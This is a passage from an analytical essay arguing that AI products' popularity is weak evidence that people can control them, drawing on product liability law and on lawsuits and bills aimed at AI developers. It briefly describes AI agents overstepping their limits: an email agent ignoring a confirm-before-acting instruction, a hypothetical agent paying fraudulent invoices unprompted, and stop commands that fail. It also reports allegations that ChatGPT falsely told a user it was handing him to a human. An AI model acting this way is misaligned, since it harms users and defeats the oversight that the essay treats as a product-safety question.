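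The growing demand for human control is weak evidence that AI systems are getting out of control. The respondents said who *should* decide, and few can have known whether a hospital is able to overrule its diagnostic software. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant link between digital skills and average acceptance in either survey. If acceptance reflected knowledge of how well people can control these systems, one might expect more skilled respondents to accept AI either more or less than others did. This is only a rough test, because the skills questions covered topics like phishing and spyware, not AI. Still, it gives no sign that the people who accepted AI knew something about it that others did not.

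### Why people use what they distrust

People often use AI systems that someone else chose. Baumann and colleagues say that organisations rush to add AI to their products for fear of falling behind, without fully considering whether the public accepts it, and that even pillows and toothbrushes now include AI.

Some people use a technology because their employer requires it. If an insurance company tells its 2,000 claims handlers to work with an AI system, the system gains 2,000 users from a single decision. The handlers may soon know its faults well, but they will go on using it to keep their jobs. The manager who chose it may never have used it. The 2,000 users therefore provide roughly as much evidence as one purchase, plus whatever the manager hears from the staff.

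People may also use an AI system only because it is bundled with another product. Someone who types a question into Google may get an AI Overview without asking for one. If a software company adds an assistant to its email program and counts everyone who sees its suggestions as a user, that count measures the popularity of the email program.

Competition can push people to adopt a technology they distrust, even when they are free to refuse it. Suppose two translation agencies distrust an AI translator because it sometimes ignores their instructions. If neither uses it, each earns 10. If only one uses it, that agency undercuts its rival and earns 14, while the rival earns 4. If both use it, prices fall, and each earns 8 after paying for the translator's mistakes. Whatever the other agency does, each earns more with the translator (14 instead of 10, or 8 instead of 4), so both adopt it and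 earn less than if neither had. Their adoption shows that neither could afford to be the only one without the translator, and they may still distrust it as much as before.

All three pressures make it more likely that an uncontrollable system becomes popular, and this weakens popularity as evidence of control. Suppose that with probability *f* a system becomes popular through such pressures, whether or not anyone can control it. Otherwise it has to win its users on merit, which it does with probability *p* if it is controllable and *q* if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then

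$$\frac{f + (1-f)\,p}{f + (1-f)\,q}$$

The refund agent from the market argument had *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, which gives a ratio of 9 when *f* is zero. If *f* is 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.92/0.28, or about 3.3. If *f* is 0.5, it falls to about 1.7, and the refund agent's popularity is hardly stronger evidence than the writing assistant's was. These probabilities are invented, like the earlier ones, but the ratio falls quickly as *f* rises for any product that depends on merit as heavily as the refund agent does.

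Use is better evidence of acceptance when people could easily have said no. It would therefore be more informative to count the people who switch on an assistant that is off by default, or who pay for one themselves when a free one would do, than to count everyone who has one on their phone. ChatGPT's paying users are better evidence in this respect than its users as a whole, though some may pay because their colleagues or competitors do.

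## Judging a product by what its users expect

People who buy a product usually expect it to be safe. Many American states apply the consumer expectations test, under which a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects. Few rules in product liability law give the public's view as much weight, but even under this one, good sales don't prove that a design is sound. Sales show at most what buyers expected, and the test also depends on how safe the product actually is.

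### What an ordinary consumer has in mind

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, made sellers liable for products with defects that made them unreasonably dangerous, however careful the sellers had been. Under comment i, a note to that section, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it.

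One of the comment's examples is whiskey. Good whiskey isn't unreasonably dangerous just because it makes some people drunk, since everyone knows that it does. Whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil, an impurity from distilling, is unreasonably dangerous because drinkers don't know the oil is there. It might still sell as well as good whiskey.

California's Supreme Court changed the test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), after a high-lift loader tipped over on sloping ground and injured its operator. The court later summarised the change in *Soule v. General Motors*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Under comment i, a product that met ordinary expectations was not defective. *Barker* made those expectations a minimum, so a design that meets them can still be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits.

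A jury applying the expectations test first considers how the injured person was using the product and whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen that use. It then decides how safely an ordinary consumer would expect the product to perform in that use. If the product performed less safely than that, the design is defective. The plaintiff must also show that the defect existed when the product left the maker and was a substantial factor in the injury.

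### Why good sales don't satisfy the test

None of those steps involves counting customers. Suppose a million parents buy a folding pram, and it sometimes folds up with the baby inside. They bought it because they expected it to stay open, so a maker who told the jury about the million sales would mostly help the plaintiff prove that expectation. Motorbikes also sell well, but their buyers know that riding one is dangerous, so an ordinary crash doesn't show that the bike was less safe than they expected.

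The *Barker* court also worried that a manufacturer might defend a machine that hurt someone by saying it was identical to the rest of its product line, and so must have been what ordinary consumers expected. Accepting this argument would excuse every design defect, including any fault in an AI model that all its users share. To avoid that result, the jury has to compare the product's safety with the safety people expected, not with the safety of other copies.

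Summer Yue had told her email agent to confirm before acting, so we know she expected it to do so. She had also chosen the agent and trusted it, which is further evidence that she expected this, but not evidence that the agent would do it.

### What everyday use can teach

*Soule* (1994) limits the test because consumers can only have useful expectations about things they know something about. In 1984, a Datsun skidded into Terri Soule's Camaro. The collision tore loose a bracket that held the front wheel and drove the wheel back into the floor beneath the pedals, and she broke both ankles. She blamed a bad weld and the design of the frame, while General Motors blamed the force of the crash. Both sides brought experts in metallurgy, biomechanics and crash testing. The trial judge told the jury that it could find a defect if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and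 the jury awarded her $1.65 million.

The California Supreme Court held that the judge should not have given that instruction in such a complex case, but it let the award stand because the mistake had done no harm. Ordinary drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should behave when two cars collide at an angle, at a combined speed between 30 and 70 miles an hour. The court limited the expectations test to cases in which users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum safety. For example, drivers can say without an expert's help that a car shouldn't explode while idling at a stoplight. In an earlier case, *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger thrown from her seat on a bus needed only photographs showing no grab bar within easy reach.

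*Soule* decides what a jury may judge without experts, a narrower question than what counts as evidence of control. But both depend on what users have had a chance to see, so the distinction carries over fairly well. People learn from everyday use whether a chatbot will rewrite a paragraph as they ask, but not whether an agent will stop in an emergency or whether its maker could withdraw a faulty version in time. Even a million satisfied users would know little about those points, just as Camaro drivers knew little about wheel brackets.

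Pennsylvania's highest court made consumers' ignorance of a danger part of one test for a defective product. In *Tincher v. Omega Flex, Inc.*, Castille (2014) wrote for the court that a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the danger is "unknowable and unacceptable to the average or ordinary consumer". A plaintiff can also prove one by showing that a reasonable person would think the risk outweighed the burden of taking precautions.

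In 2005 the Tinchers bought a house built in the late 1990s. Investigators concluded that a lightning strike near the house in 2007 had punctured the steel tubing that carried gas to the fireplace, and the gas caught fire. The tubing's wall was a hundredth of an inch thick, about as thick as four sheets of paper. The Tinchers' experts said lightning current was almost certain to puncture it, and that the maker, Omega Flex, had never tested for this. Omega Flex's experts replied that the tubing met the industry's standards, resisted corrosion and needed fewer joints where gas might leak. A jury awarded the Tinchers almost $960,000, but the Supreme Court overruled the precedent behind the jury's instructions and sent the case back without deciding whether the tubing failed the new test.

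Residents had used the fireplace for years without trouble before the fire, but their use didn't make the lightning risk acceptable, because people who had never heard of the risk could not have accepted it. Nor did it show that the tubing would survive lightning, because the tubing had carried gas only in ordinary conditions. Similarly, an AI agent's users may not know about a risk, and its record may not include the conditions that would test it.

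### Whether expectations deserve this weight

The legal scholar Douglas Kysar defended the consumer expectations test in "The Expectations of Consumers" (2003), drawing on the kind of risk perception research that Slovic and Fischhoff began. Kysar argued that an expert who weighs only costs and injuries can leave out other things people care about, such as fairness and choice, and that the test gives courts a way to take them seriously. His argument is a good reason to ask the public how much control people should have over an AI system, but the public's answer won't show how much control people actually have.

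Aaron Twerski and James Henderson replied to Kysar in *Consumer Expectations' Last Hope* (2003). The two law professors had led the drafting of the third Restatement on products liability, which had already rejected the consumer expectations test as a standard for design defects. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have abolished or restricted the test. Critics think it is vague and easy for juries to misuse. Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, quotes a 1991 study for the American Law Institute that objected to relying on "the uninformed safety expectations of uninformed consumers". It also reports a counterargument by Mark Geistfeld, who thinks the third Restatement reflected professors' dislike of the test more than what courts were deciding.

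The complaint about uninformed consumers is hard to dismiss for complicated products. *Barker* itself quotes Professor John Wade's observation that consumers often wouldn't know what to expect, because they have no idea how safe a product could be. In *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, Masterman and Viscusi add that the test works badly when consumers differ. Based on the experience of the states that used it, they conclude that nobody can apply it predictably. Chatbot users differ a great deal. A programmer may expect a chatbot to occasionally make up a function that doesn't exist, while someone who confides in it may expect it to behave like a friend.

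Low expectations cause a different problem. If everyone comes to expect that email agents will sometimes delete the wrong messages, an agent that does so is no less safe than people expect. A jury may still find the design defective under *Barker*'s second test if it creates excessive danger that the maker could have prevented. User numbers don't reveal this kind of fault, because people who have learned that an agent ignores their instructions may keep it and make backups every night. They know more about its faults than new users do, but a count of accounts doesn't distinguish them from people whose agents obey.

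Masterman and Viscusi propose a narrower test that requires much less knowledge from consumers. It applies when people have a clear expectation of what a product or component does. As an excerpt on Private Law Theory explains, the maker is liable if consumers expected the product to reduce a particular risk and it increased that risk instead. An airbag that makes crash injuries worse would fail the test. The jury would only need to know that drivers expected the airbag to reduce injuries, not by how much.

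Users of an email agent may not know how many seconds a stop command should take, but they certainly expect it to reduce the number of messages lost. If the command made the agent restart its task, the agent would fail the specific test. A stop command that did nothing might pass, because it would leave the risk unchanged. An owner could argue that she trusted the command, so she gave the agent more freedom and ran a greater risk. But the agent is uncontrollable in the relevant respect whether or not she wins that argument.

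### What Europeans are entitled to expect

European law also refers to expectations, but its standard depends less on what consumers think. Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, a product is defective if it doesn't provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or the safety that the law requires. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive with similar wording about expectations continues to govern earlier products.

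The word "entitled" matters because a court has to decide what safety the public at large may reasonably demand, and it can't do that just by taking a poll. People who are used to bad products may still be entitled to better ones, and a buyer isn't entitled to a kitchen knife that never cuts anyone, even if they expect one. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, how people can be expected to use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

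Another factor under the directive is whether the manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by supplying software updates. Such control is only one part of controllability, because a company could send its agent a new version every week and still be unable to stop a running copy quickly enough.

*A v National Blood Authority*, an English case from 2001 under the earlier rules, shows how a court can separate accepting a product from accepting its risks. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products. Doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood was infected, and for part of the period no test could identify it. The blood authorities argued that the public could not be entitled to expect the impossible. Mr Justice Burton held that liability depended on whether the public knew of the risk and accepted it, even if nobody could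 have avoided the infection. Because the public did not know, people were entitled to expect clean blood, and the infected blood was defective.

Donated blood is widely accepted. Patients agreed to transfusions and were presumably grateful for them, but they didn't know the blood could carry hepatitis, so we can't infer that they accepted that risk. Their gratitude was also no evidence that the blood was clean. Doctors knew about the risk, but this did not make the patients' acceptance any better informed.

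In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another High Court judge disagreed with Burton's view that courts should ignore whether a risk was avoidable. The blood case is also an imperfect comparison for AI, because the infected bags differed from the blood the authorities meant to supply, whereas a fault in an AI model is usually present in every copy.

There is a further difference when the question is control. Suppose a company warns every customer, in large print, that its agent may not stop when told to, and the public knows this and doesn't mind. On Burton's approach, that would be a reason to find that the agent isn't defective, though it still wouldn't stop. (The new directive makes this defence harder, because its recitals say that a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.)

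### Applying the test to chatbots

Courts are just beginning to apply these ideas to chatbots, and they first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character A.I. chatbot, blaming the chatbot's content and design for her teenage son's death. The company argued that its chatbot was a service. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the federal court in Florida treated it as a product because the complaint alleged harm from defects in its design.

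That 2025 ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. It let the product liability claims continue but didn't establish that the design was defective. The company also argued that the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. The court was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties later settled, so no jury decided what an ordinary consumer would have expected of Character A.I.

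California courts have disagreed about whether to allow product liability claims against social media companies. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which the court rejected such claims, partly because everyone uses social media differently. (The jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026.) In *Neville v. Snap*, another court let product claims against Snapchat continue and called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". SCOCAblog sides with the second court. It argues that although people see different posts, features such as infinite scroll and autoplay work the same way for everybody. It adds, in reasoning much like Burton's about blood, that the risks of these features are not apparent to users, so "there is no basis for assuming users have accepted them".

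Chatbot conversations vary even more than social media feeds, so it is hard to find a single expectation that users have of the whole product. It should be easier to find one for a specific safeguard. Users may disagree about how friendly a chatbot should be, but most presumably expect that if it offers to connect them to a person, it will.

That example comes from one of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The plaintiffs are people who say ChatGPT harmed them, or relatives of people who died. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when it was not, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They also allege that the model, GPT-4o, was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which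 concerns the death of a teenager, make a similar claim.

These are allegations, and the courts have decided much less so far. In February 2026 a judge brought together twelve cases, including *Raine* and *Shamblin* (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, and Matthew Raine opposed it. That month, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The steps reported since then have been procedural. In August the judge now in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more people filed suits in October, and their lawyers expect these to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's own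 filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service", so the dispute over what counts as a product may well come up again.

If a jury applies the expectations test, *Soule* suggests that it fits some of the allegations better than others. People don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal user to die, just as they don't need one to tell them that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight. Their expectations are less clear when signs of distress build up over months of conversation. How reliably a chatbot could detect those signs, and how many harmless conversations it would interrupt by mistake, are closer to the questions about Soule's wheel bracket.

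In a memorandum filed with the request to combine the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers also cite ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025 as evidence that consumers are at risk "at an industrial scale". A user count can be offered as a measure of exposure as easily as a measure of trust, and the count alone isn't evidence for one over the other. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT is defective, since a safe product could have as many users.

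Even a verdict for the plaintiffs would not settle whether ChatGPT was controllable. OpenAI might have been able to make it end dangerous conversations and decided not to, in which case the company had control and used it badly. Or OpenAI might have tried and failed to make the safeguards work reliably, which would be a failure of control. A jury could find the design defective in either case without saying which had happened. National Law Review quotes a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that developers don't know precisely why a generative model makes the choices it does. This makes the second explanation a real possibility, and suggests that the companies' internal documents and the expert evidence could reveal more about control than the verdicts will.

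### When sellers create the expectations

Consumers get many of their expectations from the companies that sell to them. In two articles in 1999, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that this is a serious problem for product liability law. Psychologists had found that people misjudge risks in predictable ways. Hanson and Kysar reasoned that companies would learn to exploit those errors, whether or not they understood the psychology, because those that did would outsell those that didn't. The cigarette industry was one of their main examples. If they are right, a test based on consumers' expectations partly measures the effect of the seller's advertising.

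Under the expectations test, though, a company that promises a very safe product raises the level of safety it has to provide. Judging the product by its user count adds no such requirement. The count goes up when the promise attracts customers and stays up until they find out that the promise was false.

Florida makes an allegation of this kind about ChatGPT in its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June. The state says OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe, reliable and useful for almost anything, citing an advertising campaign about running a 2,000-acre farm and the company's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It alleges that the advertisements didn't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, and that people in Florida relied on the safety claims when deciding whether to use it. Eight more states sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix describe those states' main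 charge as unfounded claims of safety.

OpenAI told the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation, so it is undecided whether the advertisements misled anyone. But if Florida is right that people signed up because of the safety claims, some of ChatGPT's popularity is evidence of how persuasive those claims were.

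A small calculation shows how much this could matter for control. Suppose the public comes to believe that a system is controllable with probability *a* if it really is controllable, and with probability *b* if it isn't. A system that people believe in becomes popular with probability 0.8, and any other system with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio for popularity is then

$$\frac{0.8a + 0.2(1-a)}{0.8b + 0.2(1-b)}$$

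If the public is fairly well informed, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the ratio is 0.74/0.38, or about 1.9. Suppose makers of uncontrollable systems then advertise them as fully under the user's control, and this raises *b* to 0.8. The ratio falls to 0.74/0.68, or about 1.1. The advertising raises an uncontrollable system's chance of becoming popular from 38% to 68% without changing the system. If advertising makes *b* equal to *a*, the ratio is 1, and popularity is no evidence of control. The figures here are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

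## Judging a product by its risks and alternatives

Many American courts prefer the risk-utility test to one based on consumers' expectations. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh the burden of avoiding them, usually with a safer design. Buyers' opinions affect some of the quantities in this comparison but don't decide the result.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

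The comparison comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke adrift in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. The attendant who should have been on board, and who could have called for pumps, had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether it was careless to leave the barge unattended. He wrote *P* for the probability that a barge breaks away, *L* for the loss if it does, and *B* for the burden of adequate precautions. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, a precaution is due when

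$$B < P \times L$$

Hand put no numbers into it. He concluded that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so for a product the useful comparison is between the actual design and a safer one. If an accident has probability *P*₀ under the actual design and *P*₁ under the safer one, the safer design is worth having when

$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

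Here *B* includes any usefulness the product loses, as well as money.

Juries don't usually see a formula. They get a list of considerations, often one that the law professor John Wade published in 1973. Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, an opinion from Pennsylvania's highest court, sets out Wade's seven factors:

1. how useful the product is to its user and to the public;
2. how likely it is to injure someone, and how badly;
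3. whether a safer substitute would meet the same need;
4. whether the maker could remove the danger without spoiling the product or making it too expensive;
5. whether users can avoid the danger by taking care;
6. whether users are likely to know about the danger, because it is obvious or because of a warning;
7. whether the maker could spread the cost of injuries through its prices or through insurance.

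Good sales are some evidence that a product is useful, since people seldom pay for useless things. They are not evidence about the fourth factor, which is often what engineers on the two sides argue about.

The third Restatement makes that factor central. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person must normally prove that such a design was available. Pennsylvania refused to adopt this rule in *Tincher*, the gas-tubing case, partly because people injured by a dangerous product might go uncompensated if no alternative existed.

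Comment g, a note to the same section, gives consumer expectations a smaller role because they affect how people perceive a danger and therefore how often it hurts them. The fact that a design meets expectations can also strongly influence the balancing, and sometimes decide it.

### An agent that acts without permission

Suppose an AI agent carries out 10 million tasks a year. In one task out of 100,000, it does something harmful that nobody authorised, such as paying a fraudulent invoice, and each of these actions costs somebody $50,000. With these invented figures, the agent takes 100 harmful actions a year and causes $5 million of harm.

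The developer could make the agent ask for confirmation before it pays or deletes anything, and let the user undo the action. These safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm, or $3.5 million a year. They would cost $2.5 million a year, with $500,000 for engineering and $2 million for delay, at 20 cents a task. They save more than they cost, so the design without them is defective.

The agent's popularity doesn't change this result. Its users might value it at $1 billion a year, but they would keep nearly all of that value if it asked them before paying. The $1 billion would matter only if the alternative were having no agent at all, which is how a developer may be tempted to describe the choice.

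The result does change with some of the other assumptions:

| Version of the example | Harm the step prevents | Cost of the step | Defective without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $3.5 million | $2.5 million | Yes |
| The step prevents only 40% of the harm | $2 million | $2.5 million | No |
| Users value the delay at 35 cents a task | $3.5 million | $4 million | No |
| The agent does 1 million tasks a year | $350,000 | $700,000 | No |
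| The agent does 100 million tasks a year | $35 million | $20.5 million | Yes |

Users' preferences matter here because the step makes them wait. If they hate waiting enough, the step isn't worth having. Measuring how much they mind would require comparing the agent with and without the step, perhaps by offering informed users both versions and seeing how much they would pay to avoid the wait. When only one version is on sale, the number of people who use it doesn't show how much they mind the delay.

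Growth in use strengthens the case for the safeguard, because the engineering costs the same however many people use the agent, while the total harm rises with every task. With these figures, the step pays for itself above about 3.3 million tasks a year, so a design that was acceptable without the step for a small product becomes defective as use grows. A developer who tells a jury how quickly people adopted the agent may therefore support the argument that it needed more safeguards.

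In every row of the table, the agent without the step misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks. Whether the design is defective depends on how much prevention would cost and how much harm it would avoid. A finding that the design is not defective is therefore poor evidence that people can control the agent, because it may mean only that control would have cost too much. A finding of defect is more informative here, because the missing safeguard is itself a means of control. If every harmful action caused the same loss, about 30 a year would remain even with the step.

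### Customers who turn a safeguard down

Courts do take one kind of acceptance seriously, which is when a maker offers a safety feature and a customer who understands it turns it down.

Concetta Scarangella drove school buses for Huntington Coach in New York State. In 1988 a colleague reversed a bus into her in the company's yard. The manufacturer sold a backup alarm only as an option, and Huntington had declined it. Huntington's president testified that the yard was in a residential area, that noise had been a problem before, and that drivers had instructions to use the horn when reversing.

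In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court ruled that a product without an optional safety feature isn't defective if three conditions are met. The buyer must know the product and its uses thoroughly, and know that the feature is available. The product must be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. And the buyer must be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without it in their own circumstances. Huntington's purchase met all three conditions, so Scarangella lost her claim about the alarm.

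Jimmy Linegar, a Missouri state trooper, was wearing a bulletproof vest issued by his force when a gunman shot him. The vest stopped every bullet that hit it, but another entered below his armpit, where the front and back panels didn't meet, and killed him. His widow argued that the vest should have covered his sides, and a jury awarded her $1.5 million. A federal appeals court reversed the award in *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990). The gap was obvious to anyone who put the vest on, and vests with more coverage were on the market, but they were hotter and harder to move in. The judges thought that police forces, rather than juries, should make that trade-off.

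Some customers of AI companies are in a similar position. A firm might switch off an agent's confirmation step for a job that uses only copied data, knowing that it can restore the copy in minutes. The firm has something to lose and is making an informed choice, so its decision is decent evidence that the agent is safe enough *for that job*. Someone who taps "don't ask again" on a phone just to dismiss a message hasn't weighed the risks in this way.

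For AI agents, the third New York condition will often be the hardest to meet. Huntington knew its own yard better than a bus manufacturer could. But an AI developer may see failures across millions of tasks, while each customer sees only a few, so the developer is usually better placed to weigh the risk. Linegar's force could also see what its vest left uncovered, whereas customers can seldom see the gaps in an agent's protections.

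Huntington had sensible reasons for its choice, but its buses still reversed without an alarm. Scarangella had not made that choice, just as Linegar had not chosen which vests his force would buy.

### When a whole industry makes the same choice

Companies also accept or reject designs, and a maker whose competitors all use the same design may offer that fact as evidence that its product is reasonable.

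Hand dealt with the argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. Adequate radios were cheap, but few tug owners supplied them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable. But he wrote that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

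Hand's decision means that custom doesn't settle the question. In *Sullivan*, Pennsylvania's judges disagreed about whether a jury should hear about custom at all. Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. He argued that a user could accidentally turn the pins so that they no longer held the platform. The maker's expert was ready to testify that most manufacturers chose this kind of pin and that the scaffold met federal and industry safety standards. The trial judge excluded the evidence about standards. When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers had to hide its certification stickers under exhibit stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

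The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. Mundy reasoned that the jury had to judge the scaffold, whereas compliance with a standard is evidence about how careful the maker was and what a standards body would think. Admitting that evidence also risks starting a side-trial about how good the standards are. Mundy distinguished the fact of compliance, which is inadmissible, from evidence of the physical features that make a product compliant, which can presumably be admitted.

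Dissenting in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Todd (2023) replied that industry practice can help a jury work out whether a safer design was feasible and what it would cost. Todd also thought it unfair that an injured person may cite a product's failure to meet a standard, while the maker may not cite its compliance. According to a count Todd adopts, 46 states admit evidence of compliance with voluntary industry standards, and only Montana shares Pennsylvania's approach. Only three of the six justices supported Mundy's opinion. A fourth agreed with the result but wrote separately about how little evidence there was of what the standards required.

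Todd seems right that custom is relevant to cost. If a safeguard were cheap and customers wanted it, at least one company would probably offer it, so its complete absence is some evidence that it is expensive or doesn't work. But companies copy one another and face the same pressure to release products quickly. If ten agents lack an undo function, ten companies may have separately decided that it wasn't worth building, or one may have decided that and the other nine copied it. Even a large and experienced trade can omit a worthwhile safeguard, as tug owners did in The T.J. Hooper.

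Mundy's distinction is more helpful for judging control. A developer's statement that its agent meets the industry standard for human oversight shows what the industry accepts. If the developer reports that the agent stopped within two seconds in 998 of 1,000 trials, that is evidence about the agent itself, regardless of what competitors do. Where a standard requires such a test, the test result is much better evidence than the certificate.

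### Objections to using the test for AI

In my worked example, I assumed we knew how often the agent misbehaves. In practice, experts could easily disagree about this, particularly for a new system.

However, a jury only needs to know whether the rate is above or below the break-even point, which in the example is about one harmful action in 140,000 tasks. If one expert estimates one in 50,000 and another estimates one in 100,000, they disagree by a factor of two, but both should find the design defective. If a third estimates one in a million, the disagreement matters, but a year of records could resolve it. Ten million tasks should produce about 100 incidents at the second expert's rate and about 10 at the third's, a difference too large to be due to chance. Someone has to recognise and count the incidents, though, and the developer usually holds the records. The National Law Review's *The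 AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the people suing OpenAI will seek this sort of material, including internal safety evaluations and the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

Records are no use for judging the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose an AI system might cause a loss of $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance. If the chance is one in 1,000 a year, the safeguard prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year and is worth buying. If the chance is one in 100,000, it prevents only $5 million a year, which is less than it costs. AI experts' estimates of the chance can differ by more than this factor of 100. The $1 trillion figure is also doubtful when much of the loss would be deaths.

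Defenders of the test can answer that courts have never had precise numbers. Hand admitted in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that the quantities he was comparing could hardly be estimated in practice, and juries regularly, if uncomfortably, put a price on deaths. One can also calculate how likely the harm must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. In this example, the break-even chance is one in 5,000 a year, so a developer who leaves the safeguard out should have good grounds for believing that the chance is lower.

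These answers clarify the disagreement but don't resolve it. Lawsuits are also a limited deterrent, because no company could pay $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing beyond a certain size of loss. For losses this large, it seems better for a regulator to make the comparison before release than for a jury to make it afterwards.

Another objection, which the National Law Review expects AI developers to raise, is that the usual analysis of alternative designs doesn't fit because nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. An engineer can propose a better pin for the scaffold, but a language model has no comparable part to replace.

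This objection is weaker for agents than it looks. The confirm-and-undo step, spending limits and a stop command that bypasses the model all work without any explanation of why the agent tried to pay the invoice, and a claimant could propose any of them. The third Restatement doesn't require a working prototype, and a jury may accept an alternative that no manufacturer has used. In California, under *Barker*, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

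The objection is stronger when the alleged fault is in the model's training. The ChatGPT plaintiffs complain of a "sycophantic design", meaning that the model pleases users and confirms what they already believe. The obvious alternative is a model trained to do this less, but retraining may change other behaviour too, and perhaps only the developer can afford the experiment. Earlier and later versions of the same model could sometimes be compared instead.

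### The AI liability bills

Legislators have proposed several answers to these problems. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over harm they cause. For claims that a developer designed a system carelessly, it adopts the risk-utility test in nearly the words of section 2(b) of the third Restatement. The claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the system isn't reasonably safe without it. The claimant doesn't have to prove there was an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable", which the Restatement illustrates with an exploding cigar.

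The bill also makes a developer strictly liable, however careful it was, if its system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the 1965 Restatement. The requirement to prove an alternative design refers only to the carelessness claim, and the bill doesn't define "unreasonably dangerous" for the strict liability claim. A claimant who can't specify an alternative design might therefore bring the strict liability claim, and courts would have to choose a test for "unreasonably dangerous".

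Two other provisions of the bill are relevant to the objections. Its definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't escape liability by saying that nobody planned them. The bill would also let a court infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, without proof of the specific fault, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects.

The bill would prevent developers from using their terms and conditions to make users waive their rights under it or to limit liability unreasonably, so a user's acceptance of those terms would not excuse a dangerous design.

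New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 goes further in favour of injured users. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill would require chatbot companies to ensure that use of their chatbots "does not cause injury to a user", and that they could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. That duty is defined by injury, without reference to consumer expectations, risk-utility or an alternative design.

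The bill follows the model in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), with some differences. The model's liability section makes a provider liable for "any injury it caused a user" through the chatbot and doesn't name a test for defects. It also says that chatbots are products for the purposes of product liability actions. Read literally, the first provision would make the confirm-and-undo calculation unnecessary, since the provider would pay for the harm even if it couldn't have prevented it cheaply. New Jersey's existing product liability statute, by contrast, generally protects a maker if no practical and feasible alternative design existed.

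Under the privacy rules in Winters and colleagues' model, a company also can't infer a user's consent to a practice from their continued use of the chatbot.

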